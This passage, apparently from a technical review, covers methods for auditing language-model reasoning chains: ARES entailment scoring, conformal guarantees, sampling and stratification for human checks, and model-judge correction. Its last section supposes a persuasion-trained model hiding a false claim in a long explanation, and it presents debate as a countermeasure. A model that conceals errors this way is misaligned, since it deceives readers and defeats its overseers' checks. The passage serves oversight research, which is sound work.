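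A more selective approach identifies which earlier steps each step uses. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs*, had a language model list the premises of each step and then checked the step against only those premises. This separates errors that a step introduces from errors that it inherits. But if the model leaves out a premise, a sound step will look unsupported.

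### How ARES scores a step

ARES (Autoregressive Reasoning Entailment Stability) scores each step using many possible sets of earlier claims as premises, and gives more weight to sets that are more likely to be sound.

The method relies on an entailment model, which takes a set of premises P and a claim H and returns E(P, H), the probability that the premises support the claim. In an example from You et al., a woman puts on running shoes and stretches by the sidewalk at sunset. An entailment model might give 0.85 to the claim that she is going for an evening run.

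The statements supplied with the question are the base claims, C₁ to Cₙ. Each has a probability of being sound, which the auditor chooses in advance. The model's own steps are the derived claims, Cₙ₊₁ to Cₙ₊ₘ. The score of the kth derived claim is

τₖ = Σ Pr(S) × E(S, Cₙ₊ₖ),

where the sum runs over every subset S of the n + k − 1 earlier claims, and Pr(S) is the probability that S is exactly the set of claims the method accepts as sound.

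To find Pr(S), go through the earlier claims in order. For a base claim, multiply by its prior probability if it is in S and by one minus that probability if it is not. For a derived claim, do the same with the entailment model's probability, given the claims already in S. (The formulas printed in the paper omit or misprint the factors for excluded claims, but its algorithm handles them correctly.)

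Suppose the entailment model sometimes accepts the errors in the algebra chain. It gives 0.1 to the miscopied fraction in step 3. It gives 0.2 to the faulty multiplication in step 4 if step 3 is among the premises, and 0 if it isn't. It gives 1 to x = 5 if step 4 is among the premises, and 0 if it isn't. The base claims and the first two steps are certain.

| Step | Score with all earlier steps as premises | ARES score |
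|---|---|---|
| 3. x/(3x − 7) = 3/5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4. 5x = 9x − 20 | 0.2 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 |
| 5. x = 5 | 1 | 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 |

ARES gives x = 5 a low score because it rarely accepts the equation that x = 5 relies on. Comparing the two columns shows whether the step is invalid or only inherits an error, which the ARES score alone doesn't show. A step that scores well when the verifier accepts everything before it, but badly under ARES, probably only inherits an error.

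Calculating the scores exactly is impossible for long chains. For the 50th derived step after 10 base claims, there are 59 earlier claims and 2⁵⁹ subsets, or about 5.8 × 10¹⁷. ARES therefore estimates the scores by sampling:

1. Start a sample by including each base claim at random, with its prior probability.
2. Ask the entailment model for the probability that the included claims support the first derived step, and record it.
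3. Include that step in the sample with the recorded probability.
4. Repeat for each later step, using only the claims included so far.
5. Do all this N times, and average the N recorded probabilities for each step.

Each subset turns up in the samples about as often as its probability requires, so the average approaches τₖ as N grows.

### How many samples it takes

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent numbers between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its expected value. For one step, the probability that the estimate is off by at least ε is at most

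2 exp(−2Nε²).

The auditor wants all m steps to be accurate at once. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, here 2m exp(−2Nε²). To keep this below δ, it is enough to have

N ≥ ln(2m/δ)/(2ε²).

With ε = δ = 0.1, a chain of 10 derived steps needs 265 samples, a chain of 50 needs 346, and a chain of 1,000 needs only 496, because the number of steps appears inside a logarithm. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, as it does with continuations. The union bound holds even though the recorded probabilities for different steps in one sample are not independent.

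Each sample covers the whole chain, so 346 samples of 50 steps could take 17,300 calls to the entailment model. Many samples contain the same premises, so the program can reuse results. You et al. needed between 3% and 31% of the samples set by the bound, depending on the dataset. On 10-step chains, they found that 17 samples per step often worked nearly as well as 265.

The guarantee covers only the sampling error. The estimate is probably close to the average that the entailment model would give over all the subsets, but that average could still be wrong. If the entailment model accepted every claim, every score would be exactly 1 and the guarantee would still hold. You et al. acknowledge that ARES depends on the quality of the entailment model.

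In the ARES experiments, a language model chose one of seven labels, which the researchers converted to a number: 1 for "very likely", 0.8 for "likely", 0.6 for "somewhat likely" and so on down to 0. These numbers are not measured probabilities, and small differences between them compound. Suppose each step in a chain relies on the one before, and gets "likely" when that step is present and 0 when it is absent. The score then falls to 0.8¹⁰ = 0.11 by the tenth step, even if every step is sound. With 0.99 in place of 0.8, the hundredth step scores 0.37, the same as the product in the first table. ARES can therefore penalise length as the product does.

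An auditor also has to choose the score below which a step counts as an error. You et al. chose the threshold that worked best on a labelled part of each dataset, but someone auditing a new kind of chain may have no labelled examples for choosing one.

### How well it works

ARES does best on chains that its developers built to contain propagated errors. In their ClaimTrees dataset, the question supplies rules such as "AZ → DG", meaning that DG follows from AZ, and a chain applies one rule after another. The developers remove a rule that the chain uses, which makes the step that uses it and every later step wrong. In one example, a step uses the non-existent rule AZ → SG, and the next step correctly applies a real rule to SG. ARES gave both steps 0, while checking each step against all earlier ones gave the second step full marks.

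The table shows macro-F1 on ClaimTrees, from the detailed results of You and colleagues. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for finding sound steps and for finding unsound ones. When half the steps are sound, a verifier that accepts every step scores about 0.33. All the methods used GPT-4o-mini. "Pairwise" is the best score at each length among four checks from ROSCOE and ReCEval.

| Steps | ARES | All earlier steps as premises | Question only | Judge of the whole chain | Pairwise |
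|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.873 | 0.673 | 0.824 | 0.803 | 0.640 |
| 10 | 0.936 | 0.538 | 0.616 | 0.750 | 0.555 |
| 20 | 0.978 | 0.440 | 0.522 | 0.586 | 0.482 |
| 30 | 0.971 | 0.387 | 0.499 | 0.482 | 0.464 |
| 50 | 0.890 | 0.340 | 0.486 | 0.385 | 0.504 |

The paper summarises these results as a macro-F1 of at least 89% for ARES on chains of up to 50 steps, while other methods fall to 30–40%. That slightly overstates the gap, since ARES scored 87% at five steps and some other methods stayed near 50%. But ARES still has a very large advantage on long chains. At 50 steps, checking each step against all earlier ones was hardly better than accepting every step.

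These results come from samples that included every base claim. Including each claim with probability 0.95, as in the main experiments, lowered the score at 50 steps to 0.867. A drop is expected because a step that relies on 20 base claims would have all of them in only 36% of samples.

Propagation does seem to explain the difference. When the researchers inserted false steps that no later step relied on, judging the whole chain and checking each step against all earlier steps both worked about as well as ARES.

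But ClaimTrees is a favourable test for ARES, because each inference only requires finding a rule in a list, so the entailment model is rarely wrong, and every error spreads to the end of the chain. On a second synthetic dataset, made from recipes with a missing ingredient, ARES scored 0.633 and the question-only check 0.589. With Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, ARES scored 0.517 on the recipes, lower than one of the ROSCOE checks, which scored 0.601.

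The gains disappear or become very small on more natural chains. PRMBench contains solutions that its developers altered to introduce errors, and DeltaBench contains long chains with labelled errors.

| Dataset and model | ARES | All earlier steps as premises | Question only | Judge of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench, GPT-4o-mini | 0.640 | 0.596 | 0.484 | 0.643 |
| PRMBench, Qwen3-4B | 0.636 | 0.641 | 0.530 | 0.675 |
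| DeltaBench, GPT-4o-mini | 0.708 | 0.699 | 0.594 | 0.381 |
| DeltaBench, Qwen3-4B | 0.498 | 0.506 | 0.579 | 0.494 |

With GPT-4o-mini, ARES ties with a plain judge on PRMBench. On DeltaBench it beats the check against all earlier steps, but by much less than scores vary between test runs. With Qwen3-4B it loses on both datasets. You et al. found that Qwen3-4B often accepted whatever claim came next, and averaging over premises can't correct that. The paper's headline figure is an average gain of 8.2 points across four datasets, but about 7 of those points come from ClaimTrees.

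ARES also added little to a verifier that was already good at the task. On PRMBench, a process reward model scored 0.749 on its own and 0.736 as the entailment model inside ARES. But on 10-step ClaimTrees chains, ARES raised the same model's score from 0.594 to 0.733.

Labelling rules may explain part of the difference between synthetic and natural chains. You et al. say that propagated errors are rarer in natural datasets and not always labelled. If a dataset counts a valid step as correct even when it relies on an earlier error, flagging that step lowers ARES's score. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sound recordings, uses a different rule. It accepts a later step that only restates the current position, but rejects one that uses an earlier error to reach a new conclusion. For example, if a chain falsely claims that a dog barks in the recording and then uses this claim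 to choose an answer, the choice counts as a propagated error.

#### Choosing between two chains

You et al. also tested whether the scores could pick the original solution over the altered version in pairs from PRMBench. They compared the two solutions in each pair by average step score and by final step score.

| Method | Share correct, step average | Share correct, final step |
|---|---|---|
| ARES | 0.73 | 0.66 |
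| All earlier steps as premises | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| Question only | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Judge of the whole chain | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Best pairwise check | 0.63 | 0.31 |

The paper emphasises the final-step results, where ARES scores far higher than the other methods. This is good evidence that ARES carries information about early errors through to the end of the chain. But an auditor can use the average instead, and averaging the simpler check gives the best result in the table, 0.79. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.045, so the data don't show which of the two methods is better at this. The other final-step results are well below 0.5, the score from random guessing, probably because ties counted as failures. A check that accepts all earlier steps will often give the last step of both chains the top score.

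### Using later steps as evidence

GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-4B are now old and weak. A stronger model might judge long chains well without ARES, or it might supply the better entailment judgements that ARES needs. More recent work addresses propagated errors in other ways but does not show which is true.

ARES never uses later steps to judge earlier ones. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* that a verifier should, because a faulty step can look plausible until its consequences appear. Their method, PRO, checks whether each block of reasoning follows from what precedes it and whether it supports the block after it. If a block passes the first check but fails the second, PRO divides the two blocks into smaller units and checks again. It then selects up to five places where the error could have started, rewrites each one separately and checks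 whether the inconsistency goes away. In a final call, the model uses this evidence to identify the source of the error.

The benefit depends on the material. On 400 solutions to primary-school problems, with Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier, PRO located the first error in 76.8% of faulty chains, compared with 71.0% for GoV, which works only forwards. But PRO accepted only 90.7% of the correct chains, compared with 97.4% for GoV, so much of its gain came from flagging more chains as faulty. The harmonic mean of the two rates is 83.2 for PRO and 82.1 for GoV.

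PRO had a larger advantage on medical reasoning with inserted errors. With Qwen2.5-32B, it located 40.0% of the errors, compared with 27.6% for GoV, though it again rejected more correct chains. This fits the argument, since a wrong diagnosis can seem reasonable until later findings conflict with it. PRO also did relatively better as problems got longer on a synthetic arithmetic task. It was slightly behind on the smallest problems but led by 56.5% to 46.6% on the largest. The experiments also tested Mukherjee and colleagues' method, but not ARES.

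### A guarantee about correctness

Conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from labelled examples, can give a guarantee about correctness. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) uses it to decide which parts of a reasoning chain to keep. A language model splits the chain into claims and draws a graph of which claims rely on which. The method gives each claim a confidence score, then removes claims that score below the threshold, along with everything that relies on them.

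To set the cut-off, the auditor needs n chains that people have labelled for correctness. For each chain, the auditor finds the lowest cut-off that leaves only correct and supported claims. They then sort these n cut-offs from lowest to highest and use the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the failure rate they will tolerate. With 99 labelled chains and α = 0.1, this is the 90th. If a new chain comes from the same source as the labelled ones, its cut-off is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined order, so there is at least a 90% chance that every claim the method keeps is correct and supported.

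This is much closer to what an auditor wants than the ARES guarantee, and it holds even if the confidence scores are bad, though the method then has to remove more claims. On competition mathematics and a second dataset, Rubin-Toles and colleagues reached 90% while keeping at least 80% of the claims. But Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models*, found that the same method kept an average of only 17% of claims on a question-answering dataset. It often kept nothing, which still satisfies the guarantee because an empty explanation contains no errors.

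Wang, Shi and colleagues apply the threshold while the model is still writing and stop it when the risk becomes too high. They say there is no general principle for combining uncertainty about single steps into a score for a whole graph, so they train a model to do it. They also add a small penalty for each new step, so the total can only rise as the chain grows.

Both versions guarantee a success rate across many chains, so a particular hard chain may be much more likely to contain an error than the stated rate suggests. The guarantee also holds only if new chains resemble the labelled ones. An auditor who calibrates the method on 20-step school problems can't rely on it for a 200-step argument from a newer model.

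## Choosing which steps and explanations a person reads

Automatic scores can be wrong, so at some point a person has to read the chain, which is slow. *When the Chain Breaks* divided 13 reasoning chains into 2,030 sentences and found that 1,171 of them contained a checkable claim. At a minute per claim, checking them would take 90 minutes per chain on average and almost 20 hours in total. An auditor with a thousand chains can read only a small fraction of them.

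What an auditor should read depends on the goal. To estimate how often a model's explanations contain errors, the auditor needs a representative sample, including explanations that look fine. To find an error in a particular chain, the auditor should start with the most suspicious steps. Those steps contain more errors than the rest, so an error rate estimated from them would be too high.

### What random checks can find

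Suppose one step in a 200-step chain is wrong, and the auditor reads 20 steps at random. The auditor has a 10% chance of reading the flawed step. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read 190 steps, so random checks offer little protection against an author who hides a single flaw.

Random checks work better when there are more errors. If b of the N steps are wrong and the auditor reads n, the chance of missing every error is

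(N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × …,

with b factors in all. With ten wrong steps in 200 and 20 steps read, this is 180/200 × 179/199 × … × 171/191 = 0.34. The auditor therefore has a 66% chance of finding at least one error.

If a share ε of the steps in a very large collection are wrong, the chance that m randomly chosen steps include no wrong ones is (1 − ε)ᵐ. Setting this to 0.05 gives m ≈ 3/ε, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. If 1% of steps are wrong, a random sample of about 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong step.

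The same formula gives an upper limit on the error rate when the auditor finds no errors. After 100 random checks with no errors, the 95% upper limit is about 3/100, or 3%, since a higher rate would produce that result less than 5% of the time. A 3% error rate still means six wrong steps in a 200-step chain. Lowering the limit to one step in 200 takes about 600 checks with no errors.

### Steps from the same chain

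These limits assume that each check provides independent evidence, but errors tend to cluster within a chain because one error leads to others. Reading 20 steps from each of five chains and finding no errors gives 100 clean checks. But if every chain were either entirely sound or entirely unsound, these would amount to only five observations, and the upper limit on the error rate would be 45%.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for this problem, which also affects tests with several questions about the same passage. Let sᵢ be the score of item i, s̄ the average of all n scores, and SE the usual standard error, which assumes independence. The corrected standard error is

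√(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)),

where the sum runs over every pair of different items in the same group and counts each pair in both orders. If items in a group tend to be right or wrong together, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows.

Suppose an auditor reads ten chains of 20 steps and finds that one chain is entirely wrong and the other nine are entirely right. The estimated error rate is 10%, with a usual standard error of 2.1 percentage points and a corrected one of 9.5. Real data are rarely this extreme, but on a reading test called DROP, Miller found a corrected standard error three times the usual one.

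Whether this correction is needed depends on how the auditor chose the steps. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that the decision to adjust is a matter of study design, and that correlation within groups is not enough reason to do it. An auditor who picks some chains and then reads steps from them should adjust, because other chains might have given a different result, but one who draws steps at random from a list of every step in the collection does not need to. The 10% and 66% figures above also need no correction, because they describe random draws from one fixed chain.

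Drawing single steps from across the collection is often impractical, though, because the reader has to understand the problem and the step's premises. Suppose that understanding a chain takes ten minutes and checking each step takes one more. In ten hours, an auditor could check one step in each of 54 chains, ten steps in each of 30, or 50 steps in each of ten. If scores within a chain have a correlation of 0.1, m steps from one chain give as much information as m/(1 + 0.1(m − 1)) independent steps. The three plans are equivalent to about 54, 158 and 85 independent steps, so checking ten steps per chain is the best of the three.

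The auditor should often sample and read whole explanations, because people rely on whole explanations and the step error rate doesn't determine how many of them are sound. If each explanation has 200 steps and 1% of all steps are wrong, 87% of explanations would contain an error if errors were independent, but only 1% would if every step in the faulty explanations were wrong.

When a model can write several chains for the same question, an auditor usually learns more by reading chains for different questions than by reading several for the same one. In an example from Miller, the chance of a correct response is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Reading one chain for each of 100 questions then gives a standard error of 5.0 percentage points, while reading two chains for each of 50 questions gives 5.8.

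### Dividing the sample between groups

An auditor who wants an error rate can make better use of automatic scores than simply trusting them. In stratified sampling, the auditor sorts the items into groups (strata) by score, reads a random sample from each group, and weights the results by group size. If group j contains a share πⱼ of all items, and a share θ̂ⱼ of the sampled items in it are correct, the estimate is

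θ̂ = π₁θ̂₁ + π₂θ̂₂ + …

The scores only sort the items into groups, so they don't need to be accurate probabilities. The estimate comes entirely from what people find, so it is unbiased even if the scores are useless. In that case, the groups will have similar error rates and the auditor will gain almost nothing from the sorting.

There are three common rules for dividing B labels between K groups. Uniform allocation gives each group B/K labels. Proportional allocation gives group j a number proportional to its size, Bπⱼ. Neyman allocation also takes account of how much the items in a group vary:

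nⱼ = BπⱼSⱼ/(π₁S₁ + π₂S₂ + …),

where Sⱼ is the standard deviation within the group. For right-or-wrong labels, Sⱼ is about √(θⱼ(1 − θⱼ)), which is largest when half the items are correct. A group in which every item is correct needs hardly any labels.

For example, suppose a verifier gives high scores to 90% of steps and low scores to the other 10%. If 2% of the high-scoring steps and 30% of the low-scoring steps are wrong, the overall error rate is 4.8%. The table shows what 200 labels achieve.

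| Rule | Labels for high-scoring steps | Labels for low-scoring steps | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random sample | About 180 | About 20 | 1.51 |
| Uniform | 100 | 100 | 1.34 |
| Proportional | 180 | 20 | 1.39 |
| Neyman | 147 | 53 | 1.21 |

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) compared these rules on models' answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions. Each model gave an answer and its confidence in it, from 1 to 100. The researchers sorted the answers into five confidence bands and merged neighbouring bands until each had at least 25 answers. Because they knew the correct answers, they could simulate an audit 5,000 times and measure how far each estimate fell from the truth, using the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error).

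GPT-5.5's true accuracy was 80.54%. With 200 labels, the estimate's root-mean-square error was 4.56 percentage points under uniform allocation, 2.46 under proportional and 2.41 under Neyman. Uniform allocation did badly because most answers fell in one or two confidence bands, and it put most of the labels in the other bands.

A plain random sample of 200 answers would have an error of about 2.8 points. Proportional allocation had an error of 2.46, which saved the equivalent of about 50 labels, while uniform allocation had an error of 4.56, worse than not stratifying at all. The drop from 4.56 to 2.46 therefore overstates the benefit of stratification. Uniform allocation is sometimes the better choice, as in the table above, where it beats proportional allocation because the small group contains most of the errors.

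The experiment audited answers rather than steps, and assumed that the human labels were always right. The formulas also apply to steps or chains, but the gain depends on how well the scores separate good items from bad ones. If the auditor samples chains and then steps within them, the standard error also needs the correction for grouping.

Choi and colleagues also use Hoeffding's inequality to guarantee a level of precision whatever the accuracy in each group. Under proportional allocation, the bound is the same as for a single step in ARES, with B labels in place of N samples. The bound is very cautious, requiring 738 labels to guarantee an error below 5 points with 95% confidence, though an error of 2.46 points suggests that 200 labels come close to that in practice.

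#### Learning where the errors are

Neyman allocation requires the standard deviation in each group, which the auditor doesn't know in advance. Choi and colleagues estimate it from a pilot sample of ten items per group. If x of the ten are correct, they estimate the group's accuracy as (x + 0.5)/11, so a group with ten correct items gets 0.95 instead of 1. An estimate of 1 would make the estimated variation zero, and the group might then get almost no further labels even if it contained errors. They then divide the remaining labels according to each group's estimated variation and number of unread items.

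The pilot items must be treated separately in the final estimate because their results influenced how many more items the auditor read. Choi and colleagues count the pilot results directly and use only the second sample to estimate the rest of the group. If a group has 1,000 items, the pilot finds nine correct out of ten, and 80% of the second sample is correct, the estimate for the group is (9 + 0.8 × 990)/1,000 = 80.1%.

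Another option is to guess the variation from the automatic scores, but this can fail badly. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested it on 19 systems that answer questions and cite evidence. People had judged whether the evidence supported each answer, which is closer to auditing an explanation than marking multiple-choice answers. Each system had 1,000 answers. The researchers used an automatic score to sort them into ten groups and simulated an audit of 250.

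Allocating labels by guessed variation instead of proportionally reduced the mean squared error for 13 of the 19 systems. The effects ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the automatic scorer gave answers in the top group a nearly 100% chance of being supported, so the rule cut that group's labels from 25 to 5. People had found only 77% of those answers supported, which means the scorer's overconfidence had moved labels away from a group where they were badly needed. When the researchers made the scores more extreme, the error increased in 26 of the 27 cases they tested, including some on human preferences.

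Liu and colleagues therefore recommend starting with proportional allocation within groups of similar scores. For most of the 19 systems, a plain random sample had 1.5 to 3 times the mean squared error of this method. The gain was smaller for estimating which of two responses people preferred, where plain sampling had 1.07 to 1.62 times the error. Too many groups can also be a problem. With 100 labels and 40 groups, 30 groups got only two labels each, and 20 groups worked better.

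### Correcting a model judge

A model judge can read every step, but its average verdict is biased if it accepts too many bad steps or rejects too many good ones. The auditor can measure and remove this bias by having people check a small sample of the steps.

In one version of this idea, which Choi and colleagues also tested, people measure how often the judge accepts correct items (s) and incorrect ones (a). If the judge accepts a share q of all items, the share that is really correct is

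θ = (q − a)/(s − a).

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of sound steps (s), 40% of unsound steps (a) and 87% of steps overall. The share of steps that are sound is then θ = (0.87 − 0.40)/(0.95 − 0.40) ≈ 0.85. The gap s − a matters most, because dividing by a small gap magnifies every measurement error.

An accurate judge can still be of little use for this. GPT-5.5 was right about 80.5% of the time, so a judge that accepted all its answers would be just as accurate but have a gap of zero. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, yet correcting its verdicts would take four times as many human labels as a plain random audit of the same precision. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairings of a judge with a model and found that the judge saved human labels in only six. On a harder set of questions with images, it saved none. Even these results favour the judge, because they were calculated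 as if its verdicts were free and the auditor could choose how many correct and incorrect items to label.

Prediction-powered inference corrects the average directly, without estimating s and a. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula

θ̂ = p̂ − (1/m) Σ (Ŷⱼ − Yⱼ).

p̂ is the share of all items that the judge accepts, and m is the number of randomly chosen items that a person also labels. Ŷⱼ is the judge's verdict on item j and Yⱼ is the person's, with 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The formula subtracts the judge's average error, which is the sum divided by m.

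For example, suppose a judge accepts 90% of 10,000 steps. A person labels 200 other steps from the same source and accepts 170, while the judge accepts 184 of them. The judge's average error is (184 − 170)/200 = 0.07, so the corrected estimate is 0.90 − 0.07 = 0.83, or 83%. The human labels alone give 85%. The corrected estimate is two points lower because the judge accepted 92% of the 200 steps but only 90% of the 10,000, which suggests that the 200 steps were slightly better than average.

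The gain in precision depends on how often the judge and the person disagree. If the judge wrongly accepted 17 of the 200 steps and wrongly rejected three, the standard error is 2.2 points, compared with 2.5 for the human labels alone. Matching that precision with human labels alone would take about 60 more labels.

The method works less well when errors are rare, as they usually are in a long chain. Roughly, the corrected estimate is more precise than one from the human labels alone only if the share of steps on which the judge disagrees with people is smaller than the share that are wrong. If 2% of steps are wrong and the judge disagrees with people on 5%, the corrected estimate can have a standard error about 1.6 times that of the estimate from human labels alone.

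A refinement called power tuning gives the judge's scores a weight between 0 and 1, estimated from the data, so that a bad judge has little influence. With large samples this should never do worse than using the human labels alone, but with few labels the weight is unreliable. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a statistical tool for these evaluations, sets a minimum of 15 labelled items. Some correction is necessary, because in the paper's simulations standard tests on raw judge scores often showed differences that did not exist.

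Stratifying by the judge's score and using the score to correct the estimate rely on much of the same information, so doing both gains less than the sum of their separate gains. In the main experiments of Liu and colleagues, after items were divided into ten groups by score, even the best possible fixed correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1.00% to 5.27%. An auditor who can choose which items people label should stratify first. Correction is more useful when people have already labeled a simple random sample of items.

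### Looking for the errors themselves

An auditor looking for errors should read the steps most likely to contain them. The error-detection tool in *When the Chain Breaks* found 80% of the wrong sentences in the paper's 13 chains, and 31% of the sentences it flagged were actually wrong. At those rates, in a 200-step chain with ten wrong steps, it would flag about 26 steps, of which eight would be wrong. Reading 26 random steps would find 1.3 errors on average. An auditor who read only the flagged steps would still have to dismiss about 18 false alarms and would miss two errors.

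When the researchers asked nine experienced users how they look for errors, some said they start with the model's plan, others with key assumptions or results, and one with places where the model repeated itself. The tool supports these strategies by labelling each step's role and drawing its links to other steps. In one case, a mathematics student started from the final answer of a 97-step chain and followed the links back to a subtraction in which the model failed to borrow. In another, about baseball statistics, a user noticed that the model first qualified a figure with "but I'm not sure" and later used it as fact.

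These strategies are sensible because an error matters most when the answer relies on it. Sixteen users rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, but the ratings don't measure how many more errors they found than they would have by reading the plain text.

#### Checking the shape of the reasoning

Errors are easier to target when chains have a regular form. In *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to write each step like a line in a program, with a name, inputs and outputs. The steps come from a short list of types, such as extracting a patient's data or evaluating a rule. A computer can easily check how the steps fit together, although it can't run them.

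To calculate some medical scores, the model must apply a list of rules to a patient's notes and add up the points. A structured audit is a hand-written test that can check whether the model skipped a rule, for example by listing five but evaluating only four. About 14% of the trained model's chains failed this test, and only 21% of those had the right answer, compared with 47% of the chains that passed.

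Other tests were less informative. On tasks that used a formula instead of rules, 49% of chains failed an exact check of the arithmetic, but those chains reached the right answer as often as the others. An answer to these tasks counts as correct if it falls within a set tolerance, so small calculation errors often don't affect the mark.

A typicality audit doesn't require hand-written tests or information about which answers were right. It uses only the order of the step names, and a statistical model estimates how probable that order is. A chain that leaves out a common step or repeats one too often gets a low probability.

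Leng and colleagues compared the third of chains with the least typical patterns to the third with the most typical. For their trained model, the less typical chains ended in wrong answers more often on both kinds of medical task. With one statistical model, accuracy on the formula tasks was 72% in the least typical third and 97% in the most typical. On the rule tasks, the difference was also about 25 points.

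The results were less reliable for Claude Sonnet 3.5, which wrote in the same format after seeing two examples. On the formula tasks, typical chains were more accurate by 11 to 33 points, depending on the statistical model, but only the largest difference was statistically significant. On the rule tasks, the least typical chains were more accurate (47% versus 33% in one comparison), though this could be chance. The model got only 38.7% of the rule tasks right, so its typical way of working was often wrong. A typicality audit finds unusual reasoning, which is useful only if the usual reasoning is good.

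Both kinds of audit can also miss errors inside a step. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a weaker model, passed each structured test on the rule tasks at least 95% of the time but got only 31.1% of the answers right. It usually wrote the right kinds of steps in the right order but carried them out incorrectly. Even for the trained model, about four-fifths of the wrong answers on the rule tasks came from chains that had passed the test for skipped rules.

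Targeting can reduce the number of checks only up to a limit. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) calculate this limit for audits that look for signs that a model trained on a particular text. If a share ρ of positions in the text is informative, random sampling needs 1/ρ times as many checks as perfect targeting. Only about 10% of positions carry any signal, so random sampling needs about ten times as many. Their practical selection rule needed about a third as many checks as random sampling, so it achieved only part of the possible reduction. An auditor of explanations should expect a similar shortfall, since knowing exactly which steps to read would mean already knowing where the errors are.

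### Estimating an error rate after targeted reading

Targeted reading gives a badly biased error rate. In the 200-step example, eight of the 26 flagged steps are wrong, or 31%, but the true rate across all steps is 5%. If the auditor instead assumes that every unflagged step is correct, the estimate is 8/200 = 4%, which is too low because it misses the two unflagged errors.

The simplest remedy is to set aside part of the reading time for random checks and use only those to estimate the error rate. Wu and colleagues did something similar when they sent experts some solutions on which their verifier was consistent, along with those on which it was uncertain. Even a small random sample can reveal a kind of error that the targeting rule never selects.

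A more efficient remedy is to use all the labels and weight each by the inverse of its probability of selection. If the auditor had probability wᵢ of reading step i, an error found there counts as 1/wᵢ errors. The estimated error rate is the sum of these counts divided by the total number of steps.

Suppose the auditor reads all 26 flagged steps and a random 20 of the other 174. Each error in a flagged step counts once, and each error in the random sample counts 174/20 = 8.7 times, because the auditor had a 20/174 chance of reading that step. If the auditor finds all eight errors in the flagged steps and none in the random sample, the estimate is 8/200 = 4%. If the auditor also finds one error in the random sample, the estimate is (8 + 8.7)/200 = 8.4%. Over many random samples, the estimates would average 5%, the true rate, but the estimate from a single chain is very noisy. Over 50 such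 chains, the standard error would fall to about 0.3 points, if the auditor wanted the rate for those 50 chains only.

The auditor must give every step some chance of selection, because weighting cannot correct for steps that could never be selected. Very small chances make the estimate unstable. If confident-looking steps have a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection, each error found among them adds 1,000 to the estimated number of errors, while most auditors will find none and underestimate the error rate. Setting a minimum chance for every step avoids these extremes, but the auditor then has to read more steps that turn out to be sound.

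The auditor also has to select items at random and record each item's chance of selection before reading any. Choi and colleagues point out that the labels alone establish little. If someone reads 200 of 8,000 answers and finds 161 correct, the true accuracy could be anything from 2% to 99.5%, because the unread answers could all be wrong or all be right. Only random selection makes it reasonable to expect the unread answers to resemble those a person has read.

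## Auditing an explanation whose author may be hiding an error

A model rewarded in training for persuading readers might put one false claim where nobody is likely to look and make it resemble the true claims around it. Automatic scores may miss the claim, and random checks seldom find a single flaw in a long text.

The hardest case is an argument shaped like a tree. Its conclusion rests on two claims, each of those rests on two more, and so on for 20 levels, ending in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 claims, called leaves. A person can judge any single leaf, but the conclusion follows only if all the leaves are true, and exactly one is false. An auditor who checks 1,000 random leaves has about a 0.1% chance of finding the false one. An even chance would require checking half the leaves, which would take more than four years of full-time work at one minute per leaf.

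### An opponent that points to the flaw

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having a second model argue against the first in front of a human judge. In recursive debate, the author model states a claim and the two subclaims it rests on. The opponent picks a subclaim it considers false, the author model splits that subclaim the same way, and they repeat this until they reach a leaf, a claim that isn't split further. With 2²⁰ leaves, this takes 20 splits. The judge reads one leaf and checks that each claim on the way down follows from its two subclaims.

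One of the paper's examples is counting the primes up to 1,048,576, of which there are 82,025. Suppose the author model claims 82,026 because it wrongly counts 1 as a prime. It then has to give a count for each half of the range. The two counts must add up to 82,026, so at least one is wrong. The opponent has counted the primes too, and picks a half with a wrong count.

| Splits so far | Range in dispute | Author's count | True count |
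|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,048,576 | 82,026 | 82,025 |
| 1 | 1 to 524,288 | 43,391 | 43,390 |
| 2 | 1 to 262,144 | 23,001 | 23,000 |
| 10 | 1 to 1,024 | 173 | 172 |
| 19 | 1 to 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

After 20 splits, the only remaining question is whether 1 is prime, which the judge can answer without counting anything. If the author had given correct counts throughout, every challenge would have ended in a true claim about a single number, and the opponent would have lost.

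The method also works for a chain of sequential steps. The author states what it has established by the halfway point, and the opponent says whether the mistake comes before or after that point. This is a binary search like OmegaPRM's, so a 200-step chain again takes about eight splits, but debate doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

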